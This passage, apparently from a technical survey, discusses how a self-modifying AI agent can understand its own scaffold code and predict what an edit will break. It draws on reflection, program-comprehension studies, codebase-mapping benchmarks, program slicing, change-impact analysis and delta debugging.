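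Bracha and Ungar also compare what several systems allowed in 2004, and the table gives part of their comparison. The Java Debug Interface and Self use mirrors.

| System | Inspect the program's structure | Change the program's structure | Change how the language works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java core reflection | Yes | No | No |
| Java Debug Interface | Yes | Limited | No |
| Smalltalk | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
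| Self | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| CLOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Java's standard reflection facilities let a program list and call the methods (procedures) of a class, but not replace their code. The Java Debug Interface also gives access to threads and stack frames, though mainly for use from a separate process. Smith's vantage-point problem arises in this commercial system because debugging has to stop threads, and a program that debugged its own process could stop the debugger as well and lock up.

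Strongtalk, a version of Smalltalk with mirrors, lets a program edit a copy of its code while the original keeps running, and then install all the changed parts in a single step. This is particularly useful for self-modification because a set of edits may be consistent as a whole but break the program if they take effect one at a time. For example, an agent might rename a field in its saved notes that one component writes and another reads. Installing the edits to both components together avoids a period in which one looks for a name that the other no longer uses.

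Changes made through reflection do not always last. A Python program can replace one of its own functions while it runs, but this doesn't change its source file. The replacement disappears at the next restart unless the program also edits the file. A system that reads only its source files would miss such a change.

### Models that a system consults while it runs

Self-adaptive systems use reflection at a coarser level. Their self-model contains things like servers, connections, loads and response times rather than the program's expressions and objects. Researchers on models at run time, including Gordon Blair, Nelly Bencomo and Robert France in 2009, adopted Maes's requirement that the model be causally connected to the system, but wanted it to describe the system in terms of the problem being solved.

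The standard design comes from IBM's work on autonomic computing, which Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess set out in 2003. It is a loop of four activities, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, which share a store of knowledge about the system. Consider how it could manage the scaffold's 10,000-character limit on tool outputs:

- The monitor records how often the scaffold cuts an output and how full the conversation history is.
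- The analyser compares these figures with targets and finds, say, that the scaffold is cutting a third of all error logs.
- The planner uses the model to choose a change, such as a limit of 20,000 for error logs only.
- The executor changes the setting, and the monitor begins to collect figures under the new limit.

Such a system can inspect whatever its designers chose to measure, and it can change whatever settings they made adjustable. Its causal connection is looser than 3-Lisp's because the model is a separate object that the monitor must keep up to date. If the monitor takes a reading once a minute, the model can be a minute behind.

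The planner may have an operational causal model, such as a formula that predicts how quickly the history fills up at each limit, which it could use to choose between limits. But engineers usually write the formula, or at least decide which settings and measurements it should relate. This works well for a few settings that they understood in advance, but it doesn't help with an edit to code that no one included in the model.

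### What a reflective system still cannot find out

Through reflection, the agent could learn that the limit is 10,000, which functions read it and what the conversation history currently contains, but not why a programmer chose 10,000. Maes points out that an object's reflective data can include documentation, its history, who created it and what constraints it must satisfy. A metaobject would therefore be a natural place to record the reason for the limit, but somebody who knows the reason has to write it there.

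Designers also decide how much of the running system to expose. Smith notes that if 3-Lisp's interpreter had left the continuation implicit, reflective procedures could not have affected the program's flow of control. According to des Rivières, 3-Lisp's self-description does not cover error handling, input and output, or the recycling of memory.

In some respects, reflection gives a program less information than its source files do. Bracha and Ungar observe that comments usually exist only in the source, and that most languages provide no objects for the statements inside a method. Reflection can also turn up things that no programmer wrote. When a Java program lists the methods of a class, the list may include some that the compiler generated. An agent that mistook them for part of the design could write code that depended on them, and a new version of the compiler might not generate them.

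### The layers underneath

The 3-Lisp tower describes how 3-Lisp runs, but a separate, hidden interpreter runs programs on the actual machine. Maes says the hidden interpreter in such systems should be guaranteed to behave exactly like the visible one. Smith left proving this for 3-Lisp to future work. If the hidden interpreter had a fault, a program could inspect every level of the tower without finding the cause. No level contains instructions for adding two numbers, because each interpreter passes additions up to the one above it, and in practice the hidden interpreter performs them.

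In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how far a program's behaviour can depart from its source code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the form that a machine can run. Thompson described a C compiler with an added test that recognises the source of the Unix login program and inserts a back door that accepts a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this test, so he added a second one, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both tests into the new binary. Both tests can then be deleted from the source. For this to work, the inserted code has to reproduce itself, much as a quine does.

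Thompson could then compile the altered source once, install the resulting binary and restore the original source. Whenever somebody used that binary to compile the clean compiler source, the new compiler would again contain both tests. Neither the compiler's source nor the login program's would show any sign of them. He added that the same trick could work in an assembler, a loader or microcode, and that it would be harder to detect at each lower level.

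An agent that rebuilt itself with such a compiler could have a complete and accurate copy of its source and still be wrong about its own behaviour. Ordinary compiler bugs can cause smaller errors of the same sort. One defence, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s, is to compile the compiler's source with an independent compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and check that the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit. A verified compiler instead comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source requires, but both approaches still rely on the hardware being trustworthy.

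### The cost to static analysis

Static analysis is the examination of code without running it. Many tools begin by constructing a call graph, which is a map of which functions can call which. Reflection makes the map unreliable because a program can choose a function by a name that it assembles while running. A Python scaffold might select a tool like this:

```
tool = getattr(tools, "run_" + name)
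```

If `name` is "search", this line fetches the function `run_search`. Searching the code for `run_search` may turn up its definition but no calls to it. An agent cleaning up its own scaffold could conclude that the function is unused and delete it, which would break the search tool. Lines like this one are one source of hidden dependencies, which are couplings missing from the graph a tool extracts from the code.

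According to *Reflection Analysis for Java*, such tools may leave parts of the program out of the call graph and may overlook changes that the program makes to its data through reflection. Li (2017) collects similar complaints from other researchers, including one team that found reflection to be the largest challenge in analysing Android apps.

Reflective code is also common. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017), in *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection*, examined 461 open-source Java projects and found that an analysis could not ignore reflection in 78% of them. Tools can resolve some uses of reflection, so analysis may fail on fewer than 78% of projects. However, Landman and colleagues found that patterns beyond the limits of existing tools were widespread, and that the tools rely on assumptions that do not always hold.

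*On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) compared the call graphs that static tools produced for 31 real Java programs with the behaviour recorded when those programs ran on existing and automatically generated tests. The median recall was 0.884, so in a typical program the tools missed about 12% of the recorded behaviour. Reflection was not the only cause, because Java has other dynamic features that are hard to analyse. The tools may have missed more than this, since the tests did not necessarily exercise all of each program's behaviour.

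A self-modifying system can recover some of the missing information by using reflection on itself. If the scaffold logs the name of each function that `getattr` returns, the agent can add those calls to the map before deciding what to delete. The log will list only tools used since logging began, so a tool that the agent needs once a year could still look unused.

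## Working out what undocumented code does by reading it

An agent can use reflection to find which functions use its limit on tool outputs, but it has to read those functions to learn what they are for, like a programmer who inherits an undocumented system. Researchers have studied how programmers do this, which they call program comprehension, since the 1970s. Their models describe people, but an agent that reads its own scaffold has the same task and can make many of the same mistakes.

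### Starting from a guess

As Tiemens (1989) explains in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, Ruven Brooks saw a program as the end of a chain of translations. The programmer begins with a problem in the world, such as sending invoices, and works through intermediate subjects such as accounting until the solution is in code. A reader reconstructs this chain from the top:

1. The reader forms a primary hypothesis about what the whole program does. The program's name is often enough for this.
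2. From the primary hypothesis, the reader derives more specific ones. If the program produces invoices, it probably reads customer records and adds tax somewhere.
3. When a hypothesis is specific enough to have visible traces in the code, the reader looks for beacons, which are details that typically indicate a particular operation. A beacon for sorting is a pair of loops around a step that compares two values and swaps them.
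4. The reader binds the hypothesis to the lines it explains and moves on to another hypothesis.

A reader has understood the program completely when every hypothesis has matching code and every line has a hypothesis to explain it. An unmatched hypothesis or an unexplained line means something is wrong. However, Tiemens notes that readers can rarely think of many alternative hypotheses, so they tend to reinterpret the code to fit the ones they already have.

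Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether programmers use beacons by letting them study a program briefly and then asking them to recall it. According to Tiemens, experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines, while novices recalled 13% and 30%. Experts sometimes remembered seeing a sort but not which kind. Beacons can mislead, since code that swaps two values may belong to an "undo" command instead of a sort.

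In the agent's scaffold, a function called `truncate_output` that compares a length with 10,000 contains two strong beacons, its name and the comparison, so a reader would soon guess its purpose correctly. If the function also has a line that exempts one tool's output, the guess doesn't explain that line, and a reader who is already satisfied with the guess may skip it.

### Starting from the statements

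When the code is unfamiliar, a reader may have no good guess to start from. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, studied what professional programmers do with such code. She tested 80 of them on short program texts and had another 40 study and modify longer programs. One of her illustrations is a small program in the business language COBOL that processes a month's orders. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

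```
clients = 0
total = 0
inactive = 0
for order in orders:
    clients = clients + 1
    total = total + order
    if order == 0:
        inactive = inactive + 1
average = total / clients
active_average = total / (clients - inactive)
print(active_average)
```

A reader can look for several kinds of information in this text. One is control flow, the order in which the statements run. Here the program sets three counters to zero, goes through the list once, divides and prints. Another is data flow, or what happens to each value. `inactive`, for instance, affects the printed result only through the subtraction near the end. A reader can also look for the conditions that trigger each action, such as the zero order that increases `inactive`, and for the goal, which is to print the average order of the clients who ordered something. Pennington points out that describing a program in terms of one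 kind of information obscures the others. For example, someone who knows only the goal can't tell whether the program goes through the list once or twice.

Pennington found that professional programmers first build a mental model of a program around its control flow, and that their task may change which relations dominate that model later. This suggests that understanding a program's steps is separate from understanding their purpose, which takes longer.

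Both kinds of flow support causal predictions. A reader can work out that removing the `if` statement would change the printed number but not the value of `average`. The reader can also find that the program divides by zero in a month when no client orders anything, a fault that no one has mentioned. But the code doesn't show why the program calculates `average` and never prints it. The calculation could be left over from an old version, or another part of the system could use the result. In Pennington's example, the explanation is in the written description of the problem, which requires both averages but only one of them in print. An agent without that description might delete the calculation as dead code.

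### Switching between the two, and reading only part

Programmers working on real systems combine these approaches. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six models of comprehension and favours an integrated one, in which the reader can switch between approaches at any time. A programmer who is tracing statements may notice a beacon for sorting, guess that the code sorts something, and look for evidence. If the search leads to unfamiliar code, the programmer goes back to tracing statements. Vans reports in a thesis (1996) that experience with the subject and with the particular code can affect how abstractly a maintainer works.

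The evidence for these models comes mostly from small programs. Pennington's study of mental representations used 200-line programs. Among experiments on the elements of comprehension, von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one that used more than 40,000 lines of code and two that used between 900 and 40,000. They also warn that most models assume the reader wants to understand all the code, whereas many maintenance tasks require understanding only part of it.

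Reading only part of a program is risky if the change affects code outside that part. In 1986, David Littman and colleagues recorded experienced programmers as they extended a personnel database program. Those who traced control flow and data flow through the whole program before changing it made changes that worked, while those who studied only the parts they expected to change made changes that failed. Littman and colleagues attribute the difference to causal knowledge of how the components interacted, which the second group lacked. The experiment was small, and few people could read a program of a million lines this way.

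*Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) describes delocalised plans, which are single ideas that a programmer has implemented in several separate places. A maintainer who sees only one of those places can misunderstand the code. In the scaffold, the limit on tool outputs and the component that condenses old history may be two halves of one plan for keeping the conversation within the base model's capacity. Each half makes sense without the other, so a reader who has found one has no obvious reason to look for the other.

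### Naur's argument that text is not enough

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, denies an assumption behind all these models, that a program's text contains enough information to reconstruct its meaning. He holds that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that code and documents are secondary. He uses "theory" to mean knowledge that lets people do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

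His main example is a compiler. One group of programmers had written it for one language, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. In several major cases, it proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

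Naur identifies three things that programmers who have the theory of a program can do and that documents cannot fully convey. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand, because they recognise which existing facility the demand resembles. He argues that rules cannot capture such similarities, just as they cannot capture the similarity between faces or tunes.

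In Naur's terms, a program therefore dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run. He calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and recommends that a new team discard the program and solve the problem again. Barn and Clark, who re-examined Naur's paper in light of modern software engineering, also favour the theory-building view over a focus on methods and notations.

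Naur's cases are too limited to prove his view, which implies that a system cannot recover the reasons behind its own code by reading it, however well it reads. They are a few episodes he witnessed or heard about, and the compiler example shows only that one group failed to absorb the documentation. His argument from similarity has also weakened since 1985, because programs now learn to recognise faces reliably from examples, without anyone having written down the criteria. A machine may therefore acquire a skill even if that skill cannot be reduced to stated rules.

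Naur also argues that some of the knowledge is not in the text, so better reading cannot recover it. His milder claim is that reviving a program's theory takes a lot of work and may produce a theory different from the original. A system that modifies itself can use a different theory if it predicts behaviour correctly.

### Programs revived without their programmers

Reverse engineers have built such theories from less material than Naur's second group had. In 2019, a group of enthusiasts released C source code that they had reconstructed from the machine code of the 1996 game *Super Mario 64*. The source code compiles to an exact copy of the game. Machine code contains no comments and few or no names, so the group had to work out what each part did and invent most of the names. The following year, other programmers used the source code to build a version for personal computers, which required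 changing how the game handles graphics, sound and input.

So people can recover enough of a program to modify it extensively without help from its authors. But the group had an unusual advantage because it could check every reconstructed function against the original machine code. This check confirms what a function does, but it doesn't show why the designers chose a particular speed or distance, or whether players' complaints led to that choice.

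An agent doesn't always need to know why code was written a certain way to edit it safely. If it suspects that its limit on tool outputs exists because of an outside service, it can test this by sending the service a longer request. If the service accepts the request, that reason either never applied or no longer does, and the agent can rule it out. Such experiments work for reasons that have observable effects, but not for a promise to a customer or a legal requirement, which the agent could break without any error message.

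### What comprehension costs people

In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues measured how much of programmers' time goes into understanding code. For ten working days, they logged activity on volunteers' computers at two outsourcing companies in China. After excluding five people with unusual hours, they had data on 3,148 working hours from 78 professional developers on seven projects, which ranged from 0.3 million to more than 5 million lines of code.

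On average, the developers spent 57.62% of their time on comprehension, 23.96% on navigating between pieces of information and 5.02% on editing code. Comprehension took a larger share on projects in maintenance than on projects still in development, and a smaller share for senior developers than for junior ones. The software inferred these activities from keyboard, mouse and window events, so the exact percentages depend on its rules, but the gap between comprehension and editing is too large for the choice of rules to matter much.

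Xia and colleagues then examined 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Comments were missing or insufficient in 46% of the sessions, documents were missing or unclear in 40%, and names were meaningless in 38%. In one case, a method opened five files under the names `br1` to `br5`, and developers repeatedly went back to the definitions to remember which was which. In 30 sessions, the developer eventually added comments to the code.

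These figures do not show how much time better comments would have saved, because Xia and colleagues did not examine short sessions in the same way. Simply comparing commented and uncommented code would not show this either. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) reports that comments tend to occur in large, complex and hard-to-read code, so commented code could take longer to understand even if the comments helped. The same paper finds that method length correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension and may account for some of their results.

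### When the people who know the code leave

A developer interviewed by Xia and colleagues said that people constantly left his maintenance project for new ones, so those who stayed had to reread the code for every repair. Two interviewees who had led the rebuilding of old systems estimated that such reading took more than 90% of developers' time. These are recollections, but other researchers have looked for measurable effects of developers leaving.

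Audris Mockus (2010) studied a large software project and found that recent departures from an organisation were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported defects. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that about 16% had lost all of the few developers on whom most of their files depended. Of those projects, 41% survived by attracting new main developers. The result gives some support to both sides of the argument about Naur. Most of the affected projects did not recover, but a large minority did, which would be surprising if only the original team could hold a workable theory. However, some of the newcomers may have had help from minor contributors who stayed, and projects can also fail because nobody wants to do the work.

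An AI agent reads much faster than a person, so the hours in these studies don't apply to it. But many agents start each session without the understanding they built up in the last one, apart from any notes they saved, so they are like new maintainers every time, even on code they wrote.

### Woods's claim about complexity

David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, has proposed that any single agent's model of a system rapidly loses accuracy as the system becomes more complex. Engineers often call this claim "Woods' theorem" and quote it from a 2017 workshop report on software failures at several companies. Each engineer in those cases had a partial and somewhat outdated picture of the system, and they had to combine their pictures to work out what had gone wrong.

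The name is misleading, since Woods generalised from cases and did not prove a theorem or measure a rate of decline. There is still reason to expect some decline, because when a system doubles in size, the number of pairs of parts that could interact roughly quadruples. If a reader can study only a fixed number of pairs, the share they can cover falls to about a quarter of what it was. The decline should be slower in a well-organised system, where the reader can ignore most pairs.

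Woods's claim is about a single agent, and his cases suggest that a group can do better if its members understand different parts of the system. A self-modifying system could try this by assigning parts of its codebase to separate copies of the base model. However, copies of one model may share blind spots, which would make comparing their accounts less useful.

### How well AI agents map a codebase

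*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) directly tested whether AI agents form an accurate picture of a program's structure. A generator produced three Python codebases of 27 to 30 modules, with uninformative file names such as `mod_a.py` and no separate documentation. An agent could take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word, to explore each codebase. After every three actions, it had to write down its current map of the modules and the dependencies between them, which did not count toward the 20.

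The codebases contained four types of dependency:

- About 67% were imports, where one file names another in an import statement.
- About 17% were calls, where code in one module uses a function in another while the program runs.
- About 9% went through a registry, which loads modules by names it finds in a configuration file. No import statement mentions these modules, much as no direct call mentions the tools that the scaffold fetches with `getattr`.
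- About 7% were data flows, where the output of one module becomes the input of another.

A reader who only follows imports would therefore miss about a third of the dependencies. Sapunov compared six language models with simple programs that extract imports. One program opens configuration files first and then follows references, and another opens files at random. The table gives the average results.

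| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 |
| Rule-based, configuration first | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| Random choice of files | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 |

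Two models mapped the dependencies better than the rule-based program, but even the best missed about 40% of them. The other four models did worse than a program that opens files at random. The two best models found every registry dependency, which suggests that they understood how the configuration file and the loading code worked together. No model found more than 7 of the 39 calls between modules, a recall of 0.18.

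The small budget explains part of the missing recall, since the agents opened only 11 to 15 files on average. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 fell to 0.457 when Sapunov gave it all the files at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose to 0.696 under the same condition. Sapunov suggests that so many files overloaded GPT-5.3-Codex, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

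Strict scoring also lowered the results. An answer counted only if the source file, the target file and the type of dependency all matched exactly. Sapunov examined 40 wrong answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that only two were made up. In nearly half, the model had confused the types, for example by listing both an import and a call where the code does both. The low figures for calls may therefore partly reflect unclear instructions about how to report them.

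### Maps that agents lose

Some models later omitted dependencies they had already reported correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions and then dropped 12 correct dependencies from its next map. Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost a correct dependency, and Sapunov doubts that the problem depends on model size.

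Keeping earlier maps in the conversation raised GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 to 0.676, from 0.538 when it drew only one map at the end. In one codebase, a more structured request for a map led the model to identify gaps and open four more modules. Keeping its maps did not improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on dependencies, but it made the model better at finding design rules.

Sapunov planted 15 or 16 such rules in each codebase, for example that one module must never import another directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at finding them, with an F1 of 0.778 under lenient scoring, but every model scored close to zero under strict scoring. All the models had scored zero with an earlier prompt that explained the answer format poorly. The planted rules included reasons for the design, so the results show that models can recover some rationale from code. But the generator left evidence of every rule in a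 test, a document or the structure of the code, so the results do not address Naur's harder case, in which the reason was never in the text.

### How far the mapping results extend

Sapunov describes the results as preliminary. Each model explored each codebase only once, with one prompt design, and all three codebases had the same pipeline architecture. The two best models' scores varied so much between codebases that their ranking means little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which could score higher than 0.676. A real coding agent can also run an import extractor or log calls while the program runs, which the experiment did not allow.

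In other respects, the test was easier than real maintenance. A scaffold with 200,000 lines has far more than 30 modules, and years of changes by different people leave irregularities that a generator does not produce. The nearest evidence from real repositories is less direct. SWE-bench checks whether an agent's repair works, and ContextBench checks whether the agent retrieved the code that people had confirmed was relevant. As Sapunov notes, neither requires the agent to describe how it understands the architecture. An agent that makes a working repair understood enough for that repair, but it may still understand the rest of the code poorly.

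### Changing the names but not the behaviour

Names and comments are beacons, so a model that appears to follow a program's logic may be relying on them instead. Renaming the variables is a way to test for this. If someone replaced `clients`, `total` and `inactive` in the order program with `a`, `b` and `c`, the program would print the same number. A reader could still predict the effect of removing the `if` statement by tracing the data flow, but might fail if they had relied on the names.

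Sabaat Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, planted bugs in 670 Java and 637 Python programs and asked nine language models to find them. They then edited the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, for example by altering names or adding code that never runs, and asked again. In roughly four-fifths of the faulty programs, a model that had found the bug no longer found it after the edits. The models were also better at finding bugs near the beginning of a program than near the end.

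Another 2025 paper, *When Names Disappear* by Cuong Chi Le and colleagues, studied the effect of names. Without meaningful names, models asked to summarise a program tended to describe it line by line instead of stating its purpose. We would expect this from Pennington's distinction, since names carry much of the information about goals. But the models also became worse at predicting a program's output, even though the output doesn't depend on the names.

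Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and finding bugs is only an indirect measure of understanding. People rely on names too. Developers struggled with `br1` to `br5`, and von Mayrhauser and Vans cite experiments in which experts did much worse on unconventional code. Relying on names matters more for self-modification than for most uses of a coding model, because names in an old codebase often no longer match what the code does. If a function called `truncate_output` now also removes passwords, a system that relies on the name could delete the function as unnecessary after raising the output limit.

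An agent can check itself for this weakness by copying its scaffold with neutral names, asking the base model to predict the effect of the same edit on both versions, and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the agent should trace the code before making the edit. Matching answers could still both be wrong for a reason unrelated to names.

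## Predicting what a change will break

An agent that has read only part of its scaffold needs another way to find out which parts an edit could affect. Software engineers have tools that list these parts from the code alone. More recently, researchers have trained models to predict breakages from records of what earlier changes did.

### What counts as an effect

The effect of an edit is the difference between how a system behaves with the edit and how it would behave without it, given the same input and starting state. This is an interventionist account of causation, in which a cause is something one could alter to change the outcome. Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026) use "cause" in this sense in *Neural Change Prediction*, where they say that code causes an effect if altering the code changes the effect.

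An agent would test the effect of raising its tool output limit from 10,000 characters to 50,000 by running its scaffold twice on the same task and changing only the limit. Logs from ordinary use are a poor substitute. Suppose the agent forgets the user's instructions more often in logged sessions with many truncated outputs. The truncation may cause the forgetting, but long and difficult tasks could cause both the truncation and the forgetting. If so, raising the limit will not help and could make the forgetting worse.

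Holding the rest of a scaffold fixed takes some care. The base model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the agent has to run each version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. It could replay recorded answers instead, but this would hide any effect the edit has on the model's later decisions. The agent also has to restore its files between runs, or the second run will start with the files as the first one left them.

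An edit's effect also depends on the rest of the system. A limit of 50,000 characters may be harmless if the conversation history has room for 1,000,000 and harmful if it has room for 200,000. An operational causal model therefore has to include the conditions under which an edit has its effect.

### Program slicing

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) describes a way to find the statements in a program that can affect a given value. The user chooses a statement and one or more variables, together called the slicing criterion. A slice is a smaller program, made by deleting statements from the original, that still gives those variables the same values at that statement. The slice has to match the original only on inputs for which the original stops.

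Here is a simplified part of the scaffold that cuts tool outputs, stores them and reports two figures:

```
 1  limit = 10000
 2  cut = 0
 3  history = []
 4  for output in outputs:
 5      if len(output) > limit:
 6          output = output[:limit]
 7          cut = cut + 1
 8      history.append(output)
 9  size = sum(len(entry) for entry in history)
10  print(cut)
11  print(size)
```

To slice this program on the value of `cut` at line 10, a slicer works backwards:

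1. It looks for statements that assign `cut`, and finds lines 7 and 2.
2. It adds the variables that these statements read. Line 7 reads only `cut` itself.
3. It adds any branch or loop that determines whether these statements run. Line 7 runs only if the test on line 5 succeeds, and line 5 is inside the loop on line 4.
4. It repeats the process for the variables in those lines. Line 5 reads `output`, which line 4 supplies, and `limit`, which line 1 sets.
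5. It stops when another round adds nothing.

The slice consists of lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so someone who wants to know why `cut` is too high can ignore the other lines.

An agent about to edit line 1 instead needs to know what that line could affect. Later researchers defined the forward slice for this purpose. The forward slice from line 1 includes lines 5 to 11, so the edit could change both printed figures. Forward and backward slices have the same average size over all the statements in a program, because each case where one statement can affect another adds one statement to a forward slice and one to a backward slice.

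Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. His example has an arbitrary calculation just before the statement `X := 1`. The statement affects the final value of X only if the calculation finishes, so a method that could always determine whether to keep the statement would solve the halting problem. Practical slicers keep any statement they cannot prove irrelevant, so they include some that have no effect.

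Code that the slicer cannot read makes this worse. Weiser has the slicer assume that a call to such code may read and change every variable the code could reach. A scaffold constantly calls libraries, the operating system and remote services, so these assumptions can quickly spread through the analysis.

### How large slices are

*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covers all the slices of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. Even with the most precise slicer in the study, the average slice contains just under one-third of the program. A slicer that ignores calling context (which call invoked a function) produces slices 50% larger. If the one-third proportion held for a scaffold of 200,000 lines, the average edit could affect more than 60,000 of them.

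*Sliced Slices* (2014) reports a somewhat lower average of 25%. It also reports an average of 10% for data slices, which include only the statements whose values contribute to the result and leave out those that only determine whether other statements run. Data slices are useful for understanding code, but an agent could not safely rely on them to predict breakages. In the example, the data slice for `cut` contains only lines 2 and 7. It omits the limit on line 1 because that limit affects `cut` only through the test on line 5.

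Programs also contain dependence clusters, which are sets of statements that can all affect one another. Mark Harman and colleagues (2009) found that most of the 45 C programs they studied had clusters covering more than 10% of the program, and some had clusters covering 80% or more. If an edit changes one statement in a cluster, that statement's forward slice includes the whole cluster and doesn't show which effects are likely. Clusters can easily form in an agent's main loop, because the result of each pass becomes the input for the next.

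Running the program can narrow the list. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) defines a slice for a single run, containing only the statements that affected the result on that input. Engineers can combine the slices from many runs and usually get a much smaller set than a static slicer would produce. But the combined set can omit code that an edit affects only on inputs nobody tried.

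### A configuration value and a distant module

Change-impact analysis applies similar reasoning to larger units, such as modules or whole services. A tool extracts a graph of which modules use which others. The user marks the part that will change, and the tool traces the graph back to find every module that uses that part, directly or through other modules. It reports these modules as possibly affected.

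Suppose a small scaffold has a settings file and eight modules. The tool finds the links below, in which each arrow points from a module to something it uses:

```
         settings (max_output = 10000)
            ^                ^
            |                |
         truncate         search
         ^      ^
         |      |
      tools   display
         ^
         |
       loop ---> prompts

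       condenser          replay
```

The module `loop` runs the agent and writes the conversation history to a file. The `condenser` program runs separately, reads this file and shortens the history when it gets too long. Developers step through old sessions with `replay`, which reads the same file. The tool finds no link between `condenser` or `replay` and the rest of the scaffold because it tracks imports and function calls but not files.

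The agent proposes raising the limit from 10,000 to 50,000. The tool follows the arrows backwards from `settings` and reports `truncate`, `search`, `tools`, `display` and `loop`. The table compares this prediction with what happens after the edit.

| Module | Predicted to break | Breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `truncate` | Yes | No | It can cut text at any length |
| `search` | Yes | Yes | An outside service rejects requests over 20,000 characters |
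| `tools` | Yes | No | It passes on outputs of any length |
| `display` | Yes | Yes | Its text panel fails above 12,000 characters |
| `loop` | Yes | No | It can write longer entries to the file |
| `prompts` | No | No | Its text does not depend on the limit |
| `condenser` | No | Yes | It runs more often and discards the user's instructions |
| `replay` | No | Yes | It cannot load entries over 32,000 characters |

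Two of the five predicted modules break, so precision is 2/5, or 0.4. Four modules break in all, so recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and F1 is about 0.44. A tool that reported all eight modules every time would have an F1 of 0.67 here, although it would not help anyone decide what to check. F1 can therefore be misleading for a small system where much of the code breaks.

The three false alarms occur because the graph records that a module depends on the limit but not whether the module would still work if the limit changed. The agent could correct them by reading the five modules on the list. The two misses are harder to correct because nothing on the list gives the agent a reason to open `condenser` or `replay`.

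### Where hidden dependencies come from

Hidden dependencies can come from shared files and from names that a program assembles while running. Services can also depend on one another through a shared database, messages, or timing, as when one service times out before another responds.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *Software World Models* with artificial systems of four to seven services. Because they generated the systems, they knew every real dependency. They removed some links to imitate what extraction tools miss, including 60% of links through shared data, 35% of calls between services and 30% of links through messages. The table shows how well following the links in increasingly detailed graphs predicted breakages.

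| Information in the graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Which component owns what | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Adding imports and packages | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Adding calls and data formats | 1.000 | 0.495 |
| Everything from static analysis | 0.778 | 0.574 |
| Adding information from the running system | 0.803 | 0.691 |

More detail improved recall and somewhat reduced precision, but the most detailed graph still missed almost a third of the breakages. These figures depend on the removal rates, which Su and colleagues chose to reflect the weaknesses of real tools. The comparison of Java call graphs with recorded runs found a smaller gap, a median of about 12%, but it covered calls within single programs rather than links between services.

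### Delta debugging

If an edit has already broken something, a system can find the cause by experiment instead of analysis. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed a method for this, called delta debugging, in the late 1990s. It starts with an old version that passes a test, a new version that fails it, and the list of edits between them:

1. Split the edits into two halves. Apply each half separately to the old version and run the test.
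2. If the test fails with one half, keep that half and split it again.
3. If the test passes with each half separately, the failure needs edits from both. Remove smaller groups of edits from the full set, and keep any reduced set that still fails.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining edit makes the test pass.

If just one of 1,000 edits causes the failure, the method needs about ten rounds and at most 20 tests. It needs more if several edits cause the failure together or if some combinations don't run.

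Zeller (1999) applied the method to GDB, a widely used debugger. A new release changed 178,000 lines, and DDD, a separate program that provides a graphical interface for GDB, no longer worked properly with it. Within a few hours, delta debugging traced the failure to a single change, which reworded "arguments" as "argument list" in a message. DDD depended on the exact wording. No graph of GDB's own code would have included this dependency, and a programmer reading the edit would probably have considered it harmless.

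Delta debugging requires a test that detects the failure, and it explains a regression only after it has happened. But an agent can save each result as a causal fact about the system. After finding that a limit of 50,000 breaks `condenser`, the agent could add the missing link to its graph before planning another edit.

### A robot that inferred its own body

A system can also use experiments to build a self-model before anything goes wrong. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006) demonstrated this on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot had sensors for its joint angles and tilt, but no information about how its parts fitted together.

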